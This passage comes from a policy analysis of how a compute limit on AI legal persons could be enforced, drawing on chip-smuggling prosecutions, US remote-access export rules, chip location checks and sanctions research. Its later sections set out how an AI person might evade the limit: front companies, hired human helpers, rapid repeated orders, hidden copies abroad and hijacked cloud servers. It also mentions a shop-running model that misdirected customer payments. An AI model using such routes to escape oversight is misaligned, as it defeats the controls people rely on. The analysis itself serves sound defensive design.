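The indictment, which no court has tested, describes an order that Lui placed with an American manufacturer in January 2024 for 27 servers with H100 chips, costing about $7.6 million. A packing list showed them going from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, one of his partners allegedly emailed a Malaysian official to say that all 27 had gone on to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*. At the time, nobody needed a licence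 to send such servers to Malaysia or Singapore. Prosecutors say that Lui gave manufacturers false papers naming customers in those countries, then used freight forwarders to send the servers on. Hindustan Times' *Greg Lui DOJ charges* adds that two Malaysian shipment companies allegedly paid Earthmade more than $176 million between January and October 2024.

If each server held eight processors, the order was for 216 H100s at about $35,000 each, including the rest of the server. At that price, $300 million would buy about 8,500 processors. This estimate is rough because some of the servers held older chips. But if the charges are true, one small reseller moved more than eight times the 1,000 processors that an AI person could hold under the example limit used earlier.

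| | **What prosecutors say went, or was meant to go, to China** | **Stage in court** |
|---|---|---|
| **Earthmade, California** | More than $300 million in servers | Owner charged, October 2026 |
| **Super Micro's co-founder and two others, New York** | At least $510 million in servers during a few weeks of 2025 | Charged, March 2026 |
| **Janford Realtor, Florida** | 400 Nvidia A100 chips, and later orders that agents stopped | Four people charged, November 2025 |
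| **Hao Global, Texas** | At least $160 million in H100 and H200 chips | Company and owner pleaded guilty, October 2025 |
| **Taiwan** | Nvidia B300 chips | Nine people indicted, September 2026 |

The figures for the Texas case come from guilty pleas, while the others come from charges. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports the Taiwanese indictments.

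The schemes differ mainly in how they got past checks. Janford Realtor was a company in Tampa that, according to prosecutors, never bought or sold any property. A chip supplier that looked it up would have found a real American company, though in an unusual line of business for a buyer of processors. In the New York case, a company in South-East Asia had bought about $2.5 billion in servers. Prosecutors allege that the defendants filled its storage space with dummy machines for inspectors to count when the real ones were already in China. Super Micro has not been charged. In a case linked to the one in Texas, workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a company that did not exist.

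The United States has been slow to list buyers by name. In late November 2026 it added Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, to the Entity List on suspicion of helping to move Nvidia chips to China. Investigators had been looking into the company since 2024, and Nvidia had stopped selling to it in June 2025, according to Engadget's *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*. Megaspeed has said its business was lawful. The November additions to the list were the first since October 2025, according to Outlook India's *US Blacklists Singapore-Based Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Espionage Probe And Alice Huang Ties*. In June, the administration had decided against adding more than 100 other companies, including the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, partly to avoid tension with Beijing. Even buyers on the list can get chips. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records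 show* (Yang, 2026) describes procurement by universities that the United States had already blacklisted.

A domestic ban on AI persons buying chips would be harder to enforce than these export controls in one respect. Smuggled servers have to cross a border, which creates packing lists, customs forms and payments to freight forwarders. Much of the evidence against Lui consists of such records. If a woman in Ohio buys 2,000 processors for an AI person, she can install them at the address on the invoice. The chips don't have to be shipped again, so there would be no shipping records to show that the AI person decides what they compute.

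### Estimates of the total

Court cases cover only the smugglers who were caught. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated the size of the whole trade in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They put the number of AI chips that reached China illegally in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The research institute Epoch AI has since estimated the total up to the end of 2025 at several hundred thousand H100 equivalents, also with wide uncertainty. The ranges are wide because nobody records successful diversions, and researchers have to rely on traders' claims, press reports and gaps in sales figures.

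Microsoft alone bought about 485,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation in 2024, according to the research firm Omdia, or more than three times the middle estimate for smuggling. The comparison with lawful sales to China looks quite different. Analysts expected Nvidia to sell about a million H20s there in 2024, a weaker chip that it had designed to comply with the controls. By BIS's measure of processing performance, an H20 does about 15 percent as much as an H100, so a million of them are worth about 150,000 H100s. If the smuggled chips were mostly H100s, smugglers may have brought in nearly as much processing performance as Nvidia lawfully sold. (The H20 is better than this suggests at running finished models, which depends more on memory.)

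The controls have therefore probably left China with far fewer chips than it would otherwise have bought, while still letting through plenty for a single AI person.

### Why renting escaped the controls

A company that can't buy chips can rent them by the hour from a cloud provider, and for most of the past two decades American export controls did not cover this. BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network is not an export, and confirmed this in 2014 (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). It reasoned that the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology; the customer receives only the results of the computation.

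That made little difference until chips became scarce in China. In October 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) stopped exporters from sending advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule did not expressly address renting. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes, and data centres there rented computing power to Chinese customers.

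BIS closed much of this gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which it released on 16 November and which took effect three days later. The rule works like this:

1. A supplier wants to send advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States.
2. It has to find out whether the data centre provides more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in Macau or in any of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, or to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there.
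3. If it knows that the data centre does or will, it needs a licence.
4. If the data centre starts serving such customers later, whoever runs it needs a licence to do so.

Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" of a forbidden use includes being aware that one is highly probable. The supplier is therefore expected to collect the data centre's records of its customer checks. If the data centre refuses to hand them over, BIS will presume that the supplier knew about a forbidden use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt.

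Total processing performance (TPP) measures a chip's speed at multiply-accumulate operations, in which it multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. AI models consist mostly of such sums. The formula is

TPP = 2 × operations per second (in trillions) × length of the numbers in bits.

An H100 can do about 495 trillion of these operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,832. A data centre therefore crosses the 12,000,000 threshold with its 758th H100. Nvidia's newer B300 has a TPP of about 54,000, according to National Law Review, so 223 of them are enough to cross it.

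A compute limit for AI persons should cap total processing performance instead of the number of processors. An AI person allowed 1,000 processors would buy the fastest ones available, and 1,000 B300s have the processing performance of about 3,400 H100s.

The threshold has a gap that a limit on AI persons should avoid. BIS adds up the computing power a customer gets from "linked" data centres, which share work over a network, but not what it rents from unconnected providers. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten such providers, and none of them would need a licence, provided they had no other customers from the listed countries. If a register kept one running total for each AI person, the second provider would see that the limit was nearly used up.

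Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule also covers customers who train or provide models for a restricted company. This provision would be well worth copying, because without it an AI person could stay within its limit and pay an ordinary software company to train its successor. The company would rent the chips in its own name, use them itself and hand over the finished weights.

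The legal basis of the rule is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS now seems to be regulating a service that foreigners provide abroad. It adds that BIS had earlier supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because BIS thought it needed Congress to grant this power. BIS claims that some renting to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, because chips in a rented data centre can be "for" the customer. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable, and a court might well ask why BIS did not make this reading public for three years. The ban on AI persons would avoid this argument because it expressly covers renting.

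Like other export controls, the rule does not cover chips that stay in the United States, so it would not stop an AI legal person in Delaware from renting 5,000 H100s in Virginia.

### Where an AI person is headquartered

BIS's test depends on where a customer has its headquarters. This is usually easy to identify for a company because the people who run it work in a particular place. In *Hertz v. Friend* (2010), a case about which courts can hear a lawsuit, the Supreme Court described a company's principal place of business as its "nerve center", where its officers direct its activities.

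An AI person might have no obvious headquarters. Suppose one is registered in Delaware and runs on servers in Ohio and Finland, and the engineer who built it now lives in Shanghai. Its headquarters could be in Delaware or wherever the copy that makes its decisions is running. That copy could move from Ohio to Finland during a customer check. The engineer's address seems a poor test if she no longer controls the AI, but a worried official might still prefer it to the other two.

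BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) apply the headquarters test to a company "wherever located", so a Chinese firm can't avoid it by opening an office in Singapore, because its head office is still in China. The test would fail for an AI person with no fixed head office, and the test of the ultimate parent would fail for one that nobody owned. An AI-run company of the kind proposed in Delaware would still have one member, so a seller could check that person or firm.

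Registration is the only one of these facts that a seller can readily check, so it would probably have to decide the matter. That would favour AI persons registered in the United States. The November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers diversion likely, but it exempts recipients headquartered in the United States. An AI person registered in Delaware might therefore be able to fill a building near Kuala Lumpur with these chips without a licence. The exporter would still have to file a monthly report giving the names of the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity. A registry for AI persons would need almost the same information.

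A statute on AI persons would do better to base its restrictions on whether the customer is an AI person or is acting for one, rather than on geography. Sellers would then know what they had to find out, but not how to find it out.

### What a cloud provider can see

The chip controls rely on several kinds of check, some of which are still only proposals. They would reveal different things about an AI person that was hiding behind a human or a company:

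| | **Status in early December 2026** | **What somebody would learn** |
|---|---|---|
| **Remote-access rule** | In force since 19 November | Who owns or controls a foreign data centre's customers, and where they are based |
| **Conditions for licensing some chips to China** | Adopted in January 2026 | Which remote users have links to China and seven other places |
| **Identity checks by American cloud providers** | Proposed in January 2024 and apparently never adopted | Names, addresses and payment details of foreign customers |
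| **Malaysian disclosure rule** | Announced in November 2026 | A data centre's chip imports and power use |
| **Chip Security Act** | A bill that seems not to have become law | Where exported chips are |
| **Nvidia's location software** | Announced in December 2025, voluntary | Where the chips of participating customers are |

Under the January 2026 conditions for licensing certain chips, BIS requires the recipient to screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, and the applicant to list remote users connected with the eight places. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports the Malaysian plan.

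The 2024 proposal came closest to a general identity check. American cloud providers would have had to verify the identities of their foreign customers and of the people who owned them, and tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Domestic customers, including any AI persons formed in the United States, would have faced no check.

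An AI person that rents under its own name is easy to count. The woman from the earlier example, who opened a trading company with her own passport and now signs whatever an AI sends her, is a harder case because she would pass each check in the table. Her name and address are genuine, she owns all the shares, and her company is headquartered in Ohio.

Provider records could still offer some clues, because a cloud provider knows how many chips a customer is using, for how long and how heavily the chips communicate with each other. Training a large model usually keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, while answering customers' questions produces smaller jobs that rise and fall during the day. A trading company with four employees that suddenly started a training run would look odd. But the provider would learn only that the work didn't fit the business, and there would be no such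 mismatch if an AI person used a software company as its front.

Resellers make this harder. A provider may rent 10,000 processors to a firm that divides them among hundreds of its own customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may now need to know about their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to ask. A statute on AI persons could require resellers to pass each large customer's registry number up to the data centre, so that the customer is counted once however many firms stand in between.

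The exemption for recommender systems shows how hard it can be to check what computing power is used for. BIS exempts computing power that a restricted company uses only for commercial recommendation software, such as programs that suggest products in an online shop. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) adds that the exemption excludes systems that incorporate generative models. The company must file a report with BIS to use the exemption. But a provider that respects its customers' privacy won't read their files to check whether the processors are also training a language model.

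### Location checks on chips

If each chip could prove where it was, dummy servers in a warehouse would fool nobody. In 2024, Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed doing this by measuring delay. Each chip would hold a secret key, and trusted computers in known places would send it questions:

1. A computer in Kuala Lumpur sends the chip a random number.
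2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
3. The computer checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. Hong Kong is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a reply would take at least 25 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip seem further away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. A smuggler might also extract the key from a chip and leave it in a small device in Malaysia, although this should be difficult if the key is well protected.

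The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips and make exporters report suspected diversion. Nvidia's software also uses delay to estimate where chips are, but customers decide whether to install it, and smugglers presumably would not. China has opposed such features, and its internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to ask whether the H20 chip had a "back door".

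For AI persons, location checks would be most useful for detecting chips moved abroad. If the woman in Ohio shipped her processors to a country that welcomed AI persons, the registry could detect the move within hours. If she let an AI use them without moving them, the checks would not reveal this, because the processors would still be at the address on the invoice.

Chips that need regular permission to run would give the registry more power. In a 2024 RAND report, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues described chips that do a set amount of computing before they need a new digital licence. A registry could issue these licences to the owner, and stop renewing them if investigators found that an AI person over its limit controlled the chips. Even a front company with perfect papers would have to keep getting approval after the sale. However, a thief with the registry's signing key could run any number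 of chips, and anyone who took over the registry could shut down the chips that hospitals and banks rely on. AI persons would also have reason to fear the registry, because it could stop them from running by refusing to renew the licences for their processors.

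## Measured results of sanctions and the differences AI persons make

Since the 1980s, researchers have estimated that sanctions work anywhere from about 4 percent of the time to more than half. Much of the disagreement is over what counts as success, and very few researchers checked whether banned goods still reached the sanctioned buyer.

### Success rates

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) is the best-known count of how often sanctions succeed. It covers 174 cases that began between 1914 and 2000, some of them split by target, goal or phase to give 204 observations. Hufbauer and colleagues scored each observation from 1 to 4 for how far the sender achieved its goal and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed. They then multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. If the sender got everything it wanted but the sanctions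 did little to bring that about, the score was 4 × 2 = 8, which counted as a failure.

On this scale, sanctions succeeded 34 percent of the time. They succeeded most often when the demand was modest, such as freeing a political prisoner (51 percent), and least often when the goal was to stop a minor military adventure (21 percent).

*Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (Pape, 1997) re-examined the 40 cases, out of 115, that the study's previous edition had counted as successes, and accepted only five. Pape judged that force had settled 18 of the other 35 and found no evidence in eight that the target had conceded anything. He classed six as not really economic sanctions and three as unclear.

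The argument is largely about whether sanctions or force deserves the credit when a government uses both. Hufbauer and his co-authors count the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War as at least a limited success, although armies were fighting at the same time. Elliott, one of the co-authors, debated Pape in the same journal, and Pape conceded little in his article there, *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. Pape seems right that force explains many of the successes, but he tests whether sanctions work alone, and governments seldom use them alone.

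Later databases are larger. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers 1,412 cases, nearly half of them trade disputes. The success rate is 27 percent if success means that the target gave in at least partly and unknown outcomes count as failures. It rises to 56 percent if negotiated settlements also count as successes and unknown outcomes are excluded. The Global Sanctions Data Base records whether senders achieved their stated goals, as judged from official sources. The New York Times (2022) reported that they did so at least partly about half the time and completely about 35 percent of the time, though two of the researchers warned that such judgements are partly subjective. The number of programmes in that database has risen sharply from about 200 a decade ago, according to *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues,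 2025), so governments still consider sanctions worth using.

These rates mostly measure how often governments gave in to demands, but a compute limit makes no demand of an AI person. Pape left out denial by distinguishing coercive sanctions from a "strategic embargo", which withholds critical goods to prevent or delay an adversary's military improvements. The five successes he found in 115 cases are therefore almost no evidence about whether a compute limit would work.

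Hufbauer and his co-authors have one category close to denial, sanctions meant to impair a target's military potential. Nine of its 29 cases (31 percent) succeeded, but the category includes both world wars. They also mention a proposal by the legal scholar Michael Malloy to judge sanctions by whether they deny goods, markets or finance, but they chose to judge them by the goals that presidents and prime ministers stated, usually a change of policy.

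The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than forty scholars and practitioners formed to study United Nations sanctions, came closer to measuring denial. For each episode, it assessed separately whether sanctions coerced the target into changing its behaviour, constrained it by denying it money, arms or technology or making them more expensive, or signalled that it had broken an international norm. Biersteker and van Bergeijk's *How and When Do Sanctions Work?* reports that sanctions succeeded at coercion in 10 percent of episodes, and at constraint and signalling in 27 percent each. The consortium's *Designing United Nations Targeted Sanctions* (2012) had put constraint at 42 percent in a preliminary analysis of fewer episodes, so the constraint figure is not very stable.

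| | **What counted as success** | **Result** | **Does it measure denial?** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hufbauer and colleagues** | The sender got at least part of what it wanted, and sanctions helped | 34 percent | Only for military potential |
| **Pape** | The target gave in because of sanctions, not force | 4 percent | No |
| **Morgan and colleagues** | The target gave in, or in the looser version settled | 27 to 56 percent | Rarely |
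| **Biersteker and van Bergeijk** | Sanctions constrained the target | 27 percent | Partly |

Even the last figure does not fully apply to AI persons. A rebel group may count as constrained if it has to pay twice as much for rifles, but an AI person that pays double for 10,000 processors still gets all their computing power.

The results also vary widely with the kind of goods. Eckert (2016), in *Statement for the Record*, told a United States Senate subcommittee that arms embargoes were the least effective UN sanctions, especially when used alone. Sanctions on commodities such as diamonds and timber constrained their targets 69 percent of the time. Most commodity sanctions take away a target's income by stopping it from selling something. The ban on AI persons stops them from buying, so an arms embargo is the closer comparison. That is discouraging for the weapons half of the ban. It is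 less so for compute, because rebels can get rifles from many traffickers across an open border, while a handful of companies design advanced processors and one foundry makes most of them.

The coercion studies are more useful for the penalties that back up the ban. Biersteker and van Bergeijk find that sanctions succeed almost half the time when trade with the sender is worth more than 10 percent of the target's economy. An AI person that earned its living from American customers would be far above that threshold. But Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions succeeded 47 percent of the time against democracies and only 28 percent against autocracies, and an AI person has no voters or opposition party to complain about the losses.

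### Threats

The threat of sanctions is sometimes enough. Counting settlements as successes, Morgan and colleagues found that senders succeeded in 262 of the 567 cases that never went beyond a threat (46 percent) and in 314 of the 845 cases where they imposed sanctions (37 percent).

This comparison overstates how often threats work, because a threat that fails and leads to sanctions is counted as a sanctions case. If all 845 sanctions cases had begun with a threat, threats would have worked in 19 percent of cases (262 ÷ 1,412). The true figure is between 19 and 46 percent, so these totals cannot show that threats work better than sanctions.

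There is still good reason to expect threats to work well. Biersteker and van Bergeijk describe imposed sanctions as a bluff that failed on both sides, since the target underestimated the sender's resolve and the sender failed to convince the target. A target that meant to give in has usually done so before sanctions are imposed. About 40 percent of the successes in changing a target's behaviour come in the first year of sanctions, while at least 60 percent of the failures last more than three years.

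A ban that applies to every AI person from its first day threatens only their suppliers until an AI person breaks it. If a cloud provider refuses an order because it fears a fine, the threat has worked, but none of these databases would record the refusal.

Advance warning also has a drawback, because targets stockpile when they expect sanctions. Congress would probably debate a compute limit for months, and a developer who planned to set up an AI person could stockpile processors in the meantime. The statute should therefore limit what AI persons hold as well as what they buy, and set a deadline for selling the excess.

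### Leakage

To estimate how many chips get through, a regulator needs to know the demand as well as the success rate. If barred buyers of all kinds want a million advanced chips a year and controls stop 95 percent of them, 50,000 still get through. Both numbers are assumptions, but not extreme ones, since the middle estimate for chips smuggled into China in 2024 was 140,000.

A state that wants a million chips to supply its companies, universities and army has a serious shortage if it gets only 50,000. The same number would be plenty for a single AI person. If a capable AI system can run on one server with eight chips, 50,000 chips are enough for 6,250 copies.

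How much the leak matters depends on the compute limit:

| **Limit for each AI person** | **Limits' worth of chips in a leak of 50,000** | **Share of the million that controls must stop to keep the leak to one limit** |
|---|---|---|
| 100 chips | 500 | 99.99 percent |
| 1,000 chips | 50 | 99.9 percent |
| 10,000 chips | 5 | 99 percent |
| 100,000 chips | 0.5 | 90 percent |

No export control on electronics is known to have stopped 99.9 percent of the goods it covered. Controls on sales will not be enough if the limit has to be as low as 1,000 chips because 2,000 would be dangerous, but fairly ordinary controls might work for a while if the danger begins at 200,000.

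The limit also affects how many chips an AI person has to smuggle. Suppose it needs 20,000 chips to become dangerous. With a limit of 1,000, it must smuggle 19,000, or 38 percent of the leak. With a limit of 10,000, it must smuggle 10,000, or 20 percent. A higher limit therefore makes the last step easier for an AI person that wants to be dangerous, but a lower one gives every ambitious AI person, including the harmless ones, a reason to look for a smuggler. The right limit depends on how many AI persons are dangerous, which nobody can know yet.

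The calculation overstates the problem in one respect, because it assumes one AI person gets every leaked chip. In practice, that AI person would have to outbid states and companies that also want the chips. If 1,000 AI persons shared the chips equally, each would get 50.

In other respects it is too optimistic. Leaks accumulate, so 50,000 chips a year that each last five years become a stock of 250,000. AI persons could also pool what they have. Sometimes a small leak is enough. In the early 1980s a Japanese company, Toshiba Machine, and a Norwegian partner illegally sold the Soviet Union a few computer-controlled milling machines. American officials blamed them for quieter Soviet submarines, though some experts thought the submarines had been getting quieter anyway. For missiles the limit is zero, so even one getting through is a failure.

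Mistakes are easier to correct when processors are rented rather than sold. If a provider discovers that a customer renting 5,000 processors is an AI person over its limit, it can cut the customer off that afternoon. It can't do this with a chip that was sold and is now running in an unknown warehouse.

### Why AI persons might be harder to exclude

Several features of AI persons seem to make them better at evading sanctions than today's smugglers and oligarchs, though some of these differences are smaller than they look.

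An AI person could set up a thousand companies cheaply, but people can already do much the same. For *Global Shell Games*, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and emailed more than 3,700 firms that form companies for clients, in over 180 countries. Nearly half the replies did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for no identity documents.

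Cloud providers have been fooled too. In 2021 Charles Parks, a Nebraska man, used two companies, one of them called MultiMillionaire LLC, to obtain $3.5 million worth of computing from two providers without paying. He used it to mine cryptocurrency, and in August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison. The price of forming a company did not prevent this, so AI persons would increase the use of a weakness that already exists.

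**Speed.** This difference is real because an AI person can make many attempts in a short time. If each order independently has a 5 percent chance of getting past the checks, 14 orders give a better than even chance that at least one succeeds, and 59 give a 95 percent chance. A human smuggler writing careful emails may need a year to place 59 orders, while an AI person could place them in a morning.

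However, a failed order can expose the buyer. If one failure in ten leads investigators to the AI person behind it, each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success and a 9.5 percent chance of exposing the AI person. Its chance of succeeding before it is found out is then only about 34 percent (5 ÷ 14.5), however fast it works. Sellers who decline a suspicious order without reporting it lose this advantage, so a duty to report refusals would matter more for AI persons than for humans.

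AI agents have had mixed results in handling money and accounts. In April 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests the skills an AI system would need to copy itself. The best models could rent servers from cloud providers but struggled to pass identity checks. That same spring, Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a small shop in its office for about a month. The model found suppliers and set prices, but customers talked it into discounts, it told some of them to pay into an account that did not exist, and the shop lost money. A second phase later that year went considerably better.

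Those were early models, and a statute should not assume that later ones will be as clumsy. Paying is also getting easier for software. Any program can create a cryptocurrency wallet without an identity check. In May 2025 the American exchange Coinbase introduced a way for software to pay for online services directly, and in February 2026 it launched wallets designed for AI agents. Identity checks therefore look like a better obstacle than payment, but they too will weaken if AI persons can hire people to pass them.

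A human smuggling ring has to recruit people, and any recruit may inform on it. An AI person can staff the whole operation with copies of itself that share its goals. But each copy uses processors that the AI person could have used to earn money. Copies of one model are also likely to write alike and make the same mistakes, which could help investigators connect orders that look unrelated. If investigators seize the weights, they can question the suspect under thousands of different conditions, which no court would allow with a human.

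An AI person has no body to imprison, but the fear of prison has not stopped many of today's sanctions evaders either. Kwek Kee Seng, the man charged over the tanker Courageous, remained at large after the ship was seized, and sanctioned oligarchs can live comfortably in Moscow. They are protected by governments that will not hand them over. An AI person running on servers in Ohio has no such protection, since the police can take a warrant to the data centre. It would be much safer if it ran in a state that welcomed AI persons, or if it had already hidden a copy elsewhere.

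Most evasion schemes need a human who can show their face, supply an address and do physical work, and such people are not hard to find. Christina Chapman kept dozens of laptops running in her Arizona home so that North Korean remote workers would appear to be in the United States. She helped them get jobs at more than 300 American companies and bring in about $17 million. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. The AI that ran a shop at Anthropic also depended on people, from a partner company, to restock its shelves.

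An AI person that paid well could surely hire someone like Chapman. But prosecutors could offer each helper a deal, which makes human help the weakest point in most schemes an AI person could run.

### What makes them easier to exclude

The strongest argument on the other side is that an AI person needs hardware to run on, which is harder to hide than the flat and telephone an oligarch needs. An advanced processor uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, slightly more than an average American home. A stockpile of 50,000 would use around 70 megawatts, as much as a fair-sized town, so the power company would certainly notice it.

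Electricity records help only with large numbers of processors. The translating AI person's 64 processors would use about 90 kilowatts, which is normal for an office building, and even 1,000 could go unnoticed in a data centre that holds 100,000. The records are therefore most useful for finding the largest hoards, which matter most, and sellers' checks are needed for the rest. If AI systems come to need far fewer processors for dangerous work, the records will become less useful.

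Payments are another weakness, although tracing money is easier than recovering it. In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a Dubai cryptocurrency exchange, and within about ten days they had moved nearly all of it through other services. Bybit's chief executive said in early March that investigators could still trace 77 percent of the money, but only 3 percent had been frozen. Tracing may be enough to enforce a ban on compute, because investigators mainly need to know which supplier was paid, and a supplier with a building and staff can't disappear like a cryptocurrency wallet.

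Sanctions could also reach an AI person's wealth as long as it kept that wealth in banks, shares and servers. In March 2023 a group of allied governments said they had frozen more than $58 billion belonging to sanctioned Russians. An AI person has no spouse or children to put in charge of a trust, though it could pay a nominee to hold its assets. It could also keep its savings in a cryptocurrency wallet that only it could open, but it would then find it harder to pay rent and suppliers.

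Lastly, the people doing the checks will have AI tools too. The US Treasury credited machine learning with helping it recover about $1 billion in cheque fraud in the 2024 financial year. Screeners have one advantage over evaders because they can compare thousands of applications, while an evader sees only its own. But false alarms limit how useful these tools are. Suppose 100 of a million buyers are hidden AI persons, and a tool catches 95 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 95 AI persons and 9,999 innocent customers. If regulators screened only the 10,000 largest buyers and all 100 AI persons were among them, the tool would flag 95 AI persons and 99 others, few enough for people to investigate properly.

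An AI person would probably be harder to exclude than a sanctioned oligarch if it wanted a few hundred processors, but easier to exclude than a sanctioned state if it wanted hundreds of thousands. For amounts in between, the difficulty depends largely on whether it can find human helpers and a government to protect it.

### North Korea and theft

If exclusion works, the people excluded may steal what they can no longer buy or earn. Eckert lists increased crime and corruption among the unintended effects of UN sanctions. North Korea is the most alarming example. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that North Korean hackers stole $2.02 billion in 2025, about 50% more than in 2024, with roughly three-quarters coming from the Bybit theft. It estimated that they had stolen at least $6.75 billion in total by the end of 2025. The UN Panel of Experts reported in 2024 that,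 according to one government, cyberattacks brought in about half of North Korea's foreign currency.

The timing partly supports the idea that sanctions drove North Korea to theft. The country exported about $2.8 billion of goods in 2016, according to South Korea's trade promotion agency. The Security Council then banned most of its exports, including coal, seafood and textiles, and by 2018 they had fallen to about $240 million. Its attacks on cryptocurrency exchanges began in earnest in 2017. By 2025, the thefts were making up for most of the value of the lost exports, before the cost of laundering.

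But North Korea was involved in crime abroad long before the broad export bans. In 1976, thirty years before the first UN sanctions over its nuclear tests, Nordic countries expelled its diplomats for smuggling drugs, alcohol and cigarettes. American investigators also blame it for stealing $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in February 2016, before the bans. Bitcoin's price also rose from about $1,000 at the beginning of 2017 to around $100,000 for much of 2025, which gave even thieves not under sanctions more to gain. Cuba has lived under an American embargo for more than sixty years without robbing cryptocurrency exchanges on anything like this scale.

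North Korea probably turned to theft because exclusion gave it a stronger motive and because it had skilled hackers and could shelter them. AI persons could well have the skill. In December 2025, researchers working with Anthropic reported that AI agents had taken $4.6 million in simulated money by attacking copies of real cryptocurrency programs. But AI persons would usually lack shelter unless a government provided it.

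The motive depends on how the ban is designed. Salib and Goldstein suggest that trade may be why economically interdependent countries are less likely to go to war than "hermit states". An AI person whose property OFAC has blocked is much closer to North Korea's position than one that may work, save and trade in every ordinary market. This is another reason to reserve blocking for serious breaches.

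The market-specific ban still leaves AI persons with a reason to steal that the North Korean case does not show. An AI person at its compute limit may have plenty of money but no lawful way to spend it on becoming more capable. Since it would lack processors rather than money, it could try to break into other people's servers instead of robbing an exchange. Criminals already hijack cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency, and the owner often finds out only when the bill arrives. Cloud providers that sell to AI persons would need to guard against theft by customers they had turned away, and a register of purchases would not include stolen computing time.
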